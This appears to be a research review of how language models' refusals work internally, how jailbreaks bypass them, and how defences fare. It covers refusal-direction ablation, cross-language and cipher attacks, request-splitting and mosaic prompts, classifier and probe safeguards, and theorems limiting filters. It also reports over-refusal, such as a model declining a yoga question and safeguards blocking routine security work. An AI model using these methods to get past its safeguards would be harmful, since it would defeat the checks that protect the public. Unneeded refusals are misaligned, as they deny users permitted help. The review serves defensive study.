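A model's activations at one position in a text are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They ran 13 downloadable models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

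r = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions.

They calculated r at several layers and positions and kept the one that controlled refusal best. To erase this direction from an activation x, they removed the part of x that lies along it. If u is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x · u)u.

In a space with two dimensions, if u is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

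The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but erasing the direction r at every layer made them refuse far fewer. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction only partly explains how these models respond. The researchers removed it from the weights of Llama 2 70B and tested the model on requests from HarmBench. The model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but to only 4.4% with the prompt.

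Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for more directions with the same effects. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions where any positively weighted mixture of the directions also controlled refusal. They also found directions that were independent in a stricter sense than being perpendicular, because erasing one barely changed how strongly the activations expressed another. On Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together disabled refusal more effectively than erasing the single direction from the older method. They could not rule out that undiscovered regions also control refusal.

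Different directions can still have much the same effect on refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But pushing the activations along any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more information.

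Even if a model had a single refusal direction, attacks would not have to follow a single pattern, because many kinds of input could fail to activate it.

### Translations, paraphrases and encodings inside the model

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) presents evidence that models represent inputs with similar meanings near one another in their intermediate layers, even when the inputs differ in language or type of data. This should help refusals carry over from one version of a request to another.

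Translations of a request do partly share a pattern. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. When the researchers erased a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests, the models complied with about 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly all the languages.

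The models separated harmful from harmless requests better in some languages than in others, though. Wang and colleagues measured this with a *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when requests lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. Harmful requests that the model failed to refuse lay between the two groups. The score is an imperfect guide to safety, since the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba even though Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German.

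In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with three languages that have less training text. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 14B complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to its activations.

| Language | Complied | Complied with English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
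| English | 4.9% | not listed | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only halved it in Tajik and Bashkir. Directions calculated from Tajik and Bashkir also controlled refusal poorly in all four languages. This may be because the model refused so few requests in those two languages that the calculation had little refusal to detect. "Compliance" here means only that the model did not refuse, so some answers may have been useless.

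There is less evidence on paraphrases. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared harmful requests that looked harmless with rewordings that made the harm obvious. In a Gemma model, the disguised wording weakened the features associated with harm and weakened those associated with refusal even more. The study suggests the harm features respond to particular tokens, such as harmful verbs, which the disguised requests often replaced. Two paraphrases can therefore mean the same thing to a person and still differ in the features that matter for refusal.

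Whether an encoding conveys a request depends on whether the model can decode it. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) found that a detector trained on activations from plain text recognised harmful content in a cipher only when the model had learned to decode that cipher. A refusal doesn't prove that the model has understood the request. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four models refused nearly all encoded harmful requests, but they sometimes refused encoded harmless ones about as often. For a Llama model, the difference between the two refusal rates was zero with one encoding and 18 percentage points with another. When the rates are the same, the model may be reacting to the encoding itself.

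### One mechanism or many?

Two studies compared how different jailbreaks work inside models and reached opposite conclusions. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on the jailbreak and on the plain request. They then subtracted this average, the *jailbreak vector*, from the model's activations while it processed other types of jailbreak that had previously succeeded.

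Subtracting the vector stopped most of the jailbreaks. Depending on the vector and the model, an average of 0 to 14% still succeeded, compared with 57 to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same size. Even a vector from gibberish strings worked against role-play and other readable jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks may work through a similar mechanism.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations which attempts would succeed. On new examples of methods in the training data, the classifiers were right at least 70% of the time. The researchers then left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data and tested the classifiers on it. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and some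 classifiers did worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that different methods exploit different features.

Both findings can be correct, because the experiments test different things. A jailbreak vector runs from the activations for a plain request, which the model would refuse, to those for the disguised one. Subtracting it moves the activations back towards a refusal, and Joad and colleagues showed that many different directions can cause refusals. Different jailbreaks may therefore all suppress refusal, but in different ways. To recognise an unfamiliar attack, a classifier has to detect how it works, which the experiment by Ball and colleagues did not require. Their collection left out Base64 and ROT13, so the results may not extend to such codes.

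Random changes to a request show a pattern in how often they succeed. Biroli assumed that a single boundary inside a model separates safe from unsafe text, and could predict success rates for up to 10,000 tries with five fitted numbers per model. But Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern in the successful texts. A developer may therefore be able to predict how often random changes will succeed without knowing which ones to block.

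### Learning from a few attacks

If attacks share patterns, a defence built from a few examples should also stop similar attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six attack strategies, including ciphers, repeated rewriting and conversations that gradually lead to a forbidden topic. For each strategy, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write about 1,000 similar attacks that made other forbidden requests. They then trained a guard classifier on these attacks and harmless messages.

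With this classifier in place, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using altered forms of the strategies fell by a factor of more than 15. For example, the original examples of the cipher strategy used a Caesar cipher or character numbers, while the altered form used Morse code. The number of harmless messages flagged rose only slightly.

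Without the generated relatives, the average success rate across original and altered attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write regular expressions from the same examples. The expressions cut the success of the original strategies by a factor of more than 15, but did much worse than the classifier on the altered forms.

All the altered attacks belonged to the six strategies in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a seventh strategy. The method also depends on someone noticing an attack soon after it first succeeds. Peng and colleagues point out that this isn't enough if a single answer can cause serious harm.

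Choi and colleagues tested unfamiliar attacks more directly. Their system, Membrane, stores what it learns as written notes and needs no retraining. Each note describes an attack strategy, when to block requests that use it, and similar harmless requests to allow. For each new request, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant, and a language model uses them to decide whether to block the request.

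The researchers used six published attacks on HarmBench requests. In one experiment, they left out each attack in turn, built the notes from the other five, and let the system learn from examples of the missing attack as they arrived. The table shows the success rates.

| Attack | No guard | Familiar attack | Unfamiliar attack | After learning from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 91.9% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 16.4% |
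| TAP (several rewrites at each step) | 93.8% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 87.2% | 22.3% | 46.6% | 27.0% |
| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 76.9% | 0.3% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| FlipAttack (altered characters) | 81.3% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (strategies learned over time) | 88.4% | 20.5% | 32.8% | 20.7% |

Notes about other attacks clearly helped, since every unfamiliar attack succeeded far less often than with no guard. But some of these attacks resembled ones already in the notes. When PAIR was left out, the notes still covered TAP, which is similar, and PAIR's success rate hardly changed. PAP, which relies on persuasion, succeeded more than twice as often when it was left out. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, because the system learned from 80 harmful requests in the main experiment and only 28 in this one.

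In another test, the researchers built the notes from a single attack and tried them on the others. On a score that combines blocking attacks with allowing harmless requests, the system got 92.8 for the same attack and 80.8 for the others. The researchers report this as keeping 87% of its performance. That figure overstates the transfer, because the system scored about 61 with no notes, averaged over a slightly different set of tests. Roughly 60% of the improvement carried over to other attacks.

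After learning from the unfamiliar attacks, the system still refused no more than 5.4% of harmless requests on HarmBench. In tests with AI agents that use tools, the success of persuasion attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The system also received helpful feedback, because another model reviewed each decision and every harmful request came with a harmless counterpart. Choi and colleagues did not test attackers who know both the guard's instructions and its notes.

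### How to tell whether the number of patterns is limited

A defence can cover a technique and still miss some of the texts that technique produces. A classifier typically scores each text and blocks those above a threshold, so a few texts from a familiar technique may score just below it. Even if the classifier misses only a tiny share of the texts, that can be a large number, and a directed search may find one.

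Wollschläger and colleagues ran a similar search against a model's own refusals, using GCG to find added text that suppressed one of their independent refusal directions. Of the resulting attacks, 36% succeeded. A short list of patterns therefore makes a defender's work easier, but it doesn't limit how many texts get through.

To find out whether the list itself is limited, researchers could count how often successful attacks use a new technique. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next observation is something new is roughly

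number of types seen exactly once / total number of observations.

Suppose a developer records 400 successful attacks, and 20 techniques appear only once among them. The chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is about 20/400, or 5%. If this figure keeps falling towards zero as the collection grows, there may be few new techniques left to find.

This estimate assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, but attackers have a reason to avoid whatever developers have blocked. A convincing test would fix the rules for classifying techniques in advance, train a defence on everything known at that date, and then leave it unchanged. Independent teams and automated searches would try to defeat it for a long period, with rewards for methods that the list doesn't cover. If the number of new techniques still levelled off, that would be good evidence of a limit for that model.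 If the unchanged defence also kept stopping new attacks, the categories would be specific enough to be useful. The researchers would have to repeat the test on later models, because a new ability, such as reading images or an unfamiliar code, can make new techniques possible.

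## How well do defences that judge meaning work?

Defences that judge meaning are meant to treat every version of a request the same way. On the quiz website that hides the capital of France, they would block "Which city is the seat of the French government?" and the same question in Finnish, but allow "When did France abolish capital punishment?". They do this by checking things that tend to vary less than the wording.

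| What the defence checks | Versions it should catch | Versions it may miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or reworded copies of the request | Added gibberish, odd spelling | Paraphrases that still work after rewording | Several runs of the model, worse answers |
| The request, with a trained classifier | Versions similar to its training data | New codes, requests split into harmless-looking pieces | A second model, some harmless requests blocked |
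| The answer | Any version that leads to a readable answer | Versions that disguise the answer too | A check that keeps pace with the model's writing |
| The request and the answer together | Disguised answers that make sense beside the request | Pairs in which both parts look harmless | A capable classifier that runs during the whole answer |
| The model's activations | Versions that the model has decoded | Harmful meanings that the activations don't clearly show | Access to the model's internals, but little computation |

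### Rewording the request and voting

GCG adds a string to a request, and *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing a tenth of the string's characters usually stopped it from working. The paper's defence makes several copies of the incoming text and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge labels each answer as harmful or safe, and the system returns an answer with the majority label.

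Suppose each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the others. If N is even and a tie counts as safe, the vote blocks the attack with probability

the sum of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t) over all t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the vote blocks 99.4% of attacks if α is 0.8, but only 3% if α is 0.2. Voting therefore works well against gibberish strings, which a few typos can break. It works less well against a persuasive paraphrase, which still makes sense with typos in it.

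With more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The success rate of PAIR, which writes readable requests, only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Voting can also stop jailbreaks that succeed by chance. The texts that succeeded in the best-of-N experiment by Hughes and colleagues worked only about 30% of the time on a second attempt. If altered copies of such a text worked equally often, harmful answers would win a vote of ten about 5% of the time.

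The defence multiplies the computation needed for every request by N, even when the request is harmless. It also makes answers worse, because the model receives damaged text. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the typos with seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrase, summary, spelling correction and translation into French. A small trained model chooses the rewrites for each request. The table compares this defence, SemanticSmooth, with three others on Vicuna 13B. The "ready-made" attacks came from a search against the undefended model, while the "new search" attacks targeted the defended model.

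| Defence | PAIR, ready-made | PAIR, new search | AutoDAN, ready-made | AutoDAN, new search | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing characters | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% | 18.7% |
| A single paraphrase | 36% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 29.8% |
| The model checks its own answer | 30% | 44% | 30% | 70% | 28.7% |
| SemanticSmooth | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% | 44.2% |

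A single paraphrase of the request looked effective against ready-made attacks, but a new PAIR search succeeded almost as often against it as against no defence. SemanticSmooth did best of the four defences and reduced accuracy on harmless instructions only slightly, but a new search succeeded on a third or more of the requests. Each test used only 50 requests, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

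One of the seven rewrites puts the request into the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same year that this change can make a model answer a forbidden request. A defence that rewrites requests can therefore turn a request the model would refuse into one it answers, which is a good reason to vote over several rewrites.

Paraphrasing can also show how a model interprets strange text. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 requests with GCG strings, it turned 83 of the strings into readable instructions, such as to write in a cheerful tone or as a poem, and dropped the other 17.

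### Training a classifier on generated versions

A guard classifier can judge a request in a single run, but it has to recognise versions of it that nobody has sent before. One option is to have a language model reason about each text using a written policy, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. OpenAI warns that this model can be slow and need a lot of computation, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

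In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had a language model write the training examples. They began with a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules describing what to block and what to allow. A model without safety training wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals.

A program then generated more examples from these by translating them, having a language model paraphrase them, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these steps. For a rule against revealing the capital of France, it might produce a question about the capital in Finnish, a paraphrase of that question, and the Finnish paraphrase in a cipher. Examples from the constitution's harmless categories, such as French cooking or capital punishment, train the classifier not to block harmless requests on related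 topics.

The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it invent new attacks. The classifiers generally detected more attacks when the training data included more kinds of transformation. More training data and larger classifiers also improved detection.

Transforming a request can change what it asks for. When Sharma and colleagues built their automated tests, they in effect checked for this by comparing an unguarded model's answers to the original and transformed requests. They discarded the transformed request if the answers overlapped too little.

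### Checking the answer

A check on the output depends much less on how the user wrote the request. The answer "Paris" reveals the capital of France whether the question was in English, Finnish or Morse code. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifier did even better when requests used transformations missing from the training data. They suggest that a new disguise for the request need not make the answer unfamiliar, and that some disguises led to poor answers that looked more suspicious.

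Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so waiting to check the complete answer before displaying it would make them feel slow. The output classifier therefore estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

A single high score ends the answer, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one position in the text then affects what the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it on a mixture:

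(1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far.

ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In a test of 10,000 answers to attacks, the complete system blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases (about 1.2%), it stopped the answer only after the model had given harmful information.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic reported on a bounty programme that tested a prototype with input and output classifiers. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, offered up to $15,000 for a success, and estimated that 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

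The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine did so for more than six questions. No report matched an unguarded model's level of detail on more than five questions.

The most successful testers mainly reworded the questions until they looked harmless, or got the model to write very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

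They also ran a sample of the testers' prompts on models with different protections. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier too reduced it to 0.5%. The first figure is probably low because many testers had changed the request itself while trying to disguise it.

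The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The researchers then built a second system, which covered chemical weapons, with many more harmless categories and a smaller model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

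Anthropic then opened a version of the system to public testing. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it over seven days, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). Four of them obtained harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one found a fully universal jailbreak.

### Checking the whole exchange

In the older design, the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer, so an attacker could split the meaning between the two. For example, a user could write that "the teapot" stands for Paris and then ask for the capital of France. An output classifier that receives only "It's the teapot" would have no basis for blocking it.

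Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this. One scattered pieces of the request through a longer text and had the model reassemble them. The other made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. These disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions.

Their remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request, then checks it again together with the answer as the model writes. In paid tests, an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

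This halves the rate, but two is a small number. If the systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. The systems also protected different models. The time needed for a complete success also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break, though from even fewer cases. Four attacks on the older design answered all eight questions, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

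The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore screened all traffic with a less compute-intensive classifier first, which passed on about 10% to the exchange classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first classifier, because they only lead to a closer check. With newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone.

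Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme may therefore miss jailbreaks that attackers with more skill or time would find.

### Reading the model's activations

The protected model has to process a request's meaning before it can answer, and a safeguard can reuse that computation. A *linear probe* multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

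Probes should work on any disguise that the model has decoded, as a detector did in *Trojan-Speak*, though they still need suitable training.

Training a probe to watch an answer as it appears raises a difficulty. The training data labels a whole exchange as harmful, even if its first half is innocent. If every position counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and give each position a weight of

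e^(its score) / the sum of e^(score) over all positions.

If three positions score −2, −1 and 3, their weights are about 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%, so the probe learns mainly from the suspicious passage. In a harmless exchange, the same formula heavily penalises a confident false alarm. The averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering a false alarm.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. The system combines their two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs and shows how much computing power each uses relative to the oldest.

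| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They did find one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

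The refusal rate on real traffic fell from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. Most of that fall doesn't come from the probe or the exchange classifier, since the researchers' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The earlier figure also came from just 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations.

### Account monitoring and rate limits

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported automated attacks that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after 660,000 queries and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after 800,000. The classifiers flagged many of these queries. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they note that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. They conclude that developers need to monitor groups of queries as well as single exchanges.

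Limits on each account make such a search much harder. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost two years to make 660,000 queries. If the classifier flagged one query in ten and the service closed an account after 100 flags, each account would last about 1,000 queries, and the search would use up about 660 accounts. An attacker could still spread the queries across many accounts, so the service also has to look for similar traffic from different users.

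Monitoring is most useful while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. Someone who already has a universal jailbreak needs only a few queries and may trigger no flags. A developer has to review conversations afterwards to catch these attacks, and retrain the classifier on any that succeeded.

Monitoring can also penalise the wrong people. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 messages gets 0.5 refusals on average. If refusals fell at random, fewer than one such user in 5,000 would get five or more. But refusals tend to concentrate on certain subjects, so a toxicologist could get five in an afternoon. A service that closes accounts automatically therefore needs to let such people appeal or verify who they are.

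Safeguards inside the service can also use this kind of evidence. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations.

### How hard the newest safeguards are to break

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The improvement was uneven, with jailbreaks for biological misuse taking about 5 hours and those for other harmful content about 10 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, which suggests that resistance depends mainly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards.

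The UK AI Security Institute has nevertheless found jailbreaks for every model it has tested.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result doesn't show how many requests would get through if an attacker repeatedly tried different versions of them.

Anthropic reports its results using a different measure, a five-level scale it proposed in 2026 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a higher rating if it gives attackers abilities they didn't already have, works on many tasks, needs little skill to use, and is easy to find. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level, "critical", for Claude Fable 5.1, but this doesn't show how many less severe ones exist.

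### Harmless requests that get blocked

The developer of a classifier chooses the score at which it blocks a text. A lower threshold catches more disguised versions of a forbidden request, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some harmless and low-risk requests. It calls these requests a "safety margin", which it made larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

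Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders often need the same information. For example, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to fix known flaws in software but not to write programs that exploit them. The user's purpose may not be clear from a request about a flaw. Anthropic therefore blocks some tasks that security professionals do every day, and says it will continue until it has better ways to give access only to trustworthy users.

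A low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a much higher one in sensitive fields. Sharma and colleagues found that their second system increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a more extreme example from an outside test, in which Fable 5's accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered. If blocked questions caused the whole drop, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions.

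A service can do less harm to users with harmless requests by sending suspicious requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. In a test of AI agents called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards sent to it. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, but the flagged tasks were at least attempted. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5.

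Models without separate classifiers face the same trade-off. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, tested how well five small models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look suspicious. They placed models and prompts on a common scale, where a model with ability θ handles a prompt of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

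The table uses this formula and their results to give each model's chance of responding correctly to a prompt of difficulty 0. A model with the average ability of their nine reference models would get such a prompt right half the time.

| Model | Refuses a harmful request | Answers a suspicious-looking harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 97% | 10% |
| phi-4 | 90% | 44% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 86% | 24% |
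| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 74% | 61% |
| granite-4.1-8b | 57% | 37% |

Falcon was the strictest model and also the worst at answering harmless requests. But olmo refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than granite did, and phi-4 did better on both measures than its reasoning-trained version. Better training can therefore sometimes improve both.

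## Is there a proof that no filter can catch every version?

Even the best defences researchers have tested let some versions of a forbidden request through, and two groups have proved theorems that limit what better engineering can achieve. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proved that a filter much faster than the model it protects can fail to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The theorems rule out a filter that works perfectly for all possible models and users, but they don't show that every filter must fail on every real chatbot.

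### Judging a program by what it does

Users can send a chatbot a computer program or ask for one, so a filter may have to check programs. Suppose the quiz website that hides the capital of France has to block every program that prints "Paris". A program can build the word from character numbers, so searching the code for "Paris" isn't enough, and the filter has to work out what the program will print.

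No filter can correctly tell, for every program, whether it prints "Paris". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect "Paris" filter existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden, then prints "Paris". The new program prints "Paris" exactly when P stops, so we could use the filter to tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect filter can't exist.

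*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends this argument to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Such a property is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Their version concerns the results a program returns, but a program can do damage without returning any. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore proves a version for the actions a program performs while it runs.

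Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it concerns programs of any length on computers with unlimited memory. A chatbot handles only finitely many texts, because their length is limited. In principle, a table could list the correct verdict for each one, though it would be far too large to build. Amer and colleagues prove that a perfect filter always exists in this case, but that no general method can produce it for every length limit.

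A developer can get certainty more easily by limiting how long programs run. If the quiz website stops every program after a million steps, the filter can run each one in isolation for that many steps and check whether it prints "Paris". Without such a limit, judging programs is difficult in practice as well as in theory. Glukhov and colleagues cite the example of antivirus software, whose developers face opponents who write programs to evade detection.

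### Every output or none

Most forbidden answers aren't programs, so Glukhov and colleagues proved a second theorem for any text of limited length. It relies on their principle that a forbidden text stays forbidden after any transformation the user can undo. The filter checks only the model's answer and has no information about which transformations the user can undo.

Suppose the filter forbids "Paris" and permits "Hello". A user could give the model a rule that swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. "Hello" would then mean "Paris", so the filter should block it. Because any user might have done this, the filter must always block "Hello" to block the forbidden answer in every case. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must permit every output or none.

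The proof assumes the model can apply any rule without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues noted that models in 2023 often got arithmetic wrong, but expected tools for running code to help. Newer models handle many ciphers well, but not all.

A more serious problem is that the rule may contain the harmful information. Someone who writes a rule that swaps "Hello" and "Paris" must already have thought of Paris. The rule could cover several candidates, with "Hello" for Paris, "Thanks" for Lyon and "Goodbye" for Marseille. The user then learns from the reply "Hello" which candidate is right, and that may be all they need. But if the forbidden answer is a long set of instructions, the user would have to write the instructions first.

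A general cipher avoids this difficulty because it works on any text, but its output usually looks strange. Moving each letter of "Paris" three places along the alphabet gives "Sdulv", which a filter could reject as unreadable. Glukhov and colleagues also describe stronger encryption, where the user and the model first agree on a secret key. If the key is random and as long as the message, "Sdulv" could stand for any five-letter word, and no amount of computation can determine which. A filter could still reject all unreadable text, but it would also block harmless codes.

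By the theorem's standard, a filter must also never be wrong. If one user in a million used "Hello" as a code for "Paris", a filter that permitted "Hello" would fail, even though it would rarely be wrong. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only filters that check the answer alone, not those that also check the request, where the user may have typed the rule for the code.

For texts of limited length, whether a perfect filter exists depends on how "forbidden" is defined. Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set and prove that a perfect filter exists. Glukhov and colleagues prove that none exists if whether a text is forbidden depends on what its recipient can decode.

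### Harmless answers that add up

A user can also collect a forbidden answer in pieces. In one conversation with the quiz website, someone asks where the Louvre is, and the model answers "Paris". In another, they ask whether the Louvre is in the French capital, and the model answers "Yes". Neither answer alone reveals that Paris is the capital of France, but together they do. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests *mosaic prompts*. A filter that checks each conversation separately can't detect the combination, however well it judges meaning.

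The attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Any forbidden text is made of permitted letters, for example, but someone who could put the letters in the right order would already have the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the risk should be assessed case by case.

In the worst case, the filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user tells the model to convert the forbidden answer into binary digits and asks for one digit per conversation. At eight digits per character, "Paris" takes 40 questions, and an answer of 6,000 characters takes 48,000. No filter on the answers can prevent this unless it permits only one answer. But a filter on the requests might recognise the instructions, and account monitoring could detect thousands of similar questions.

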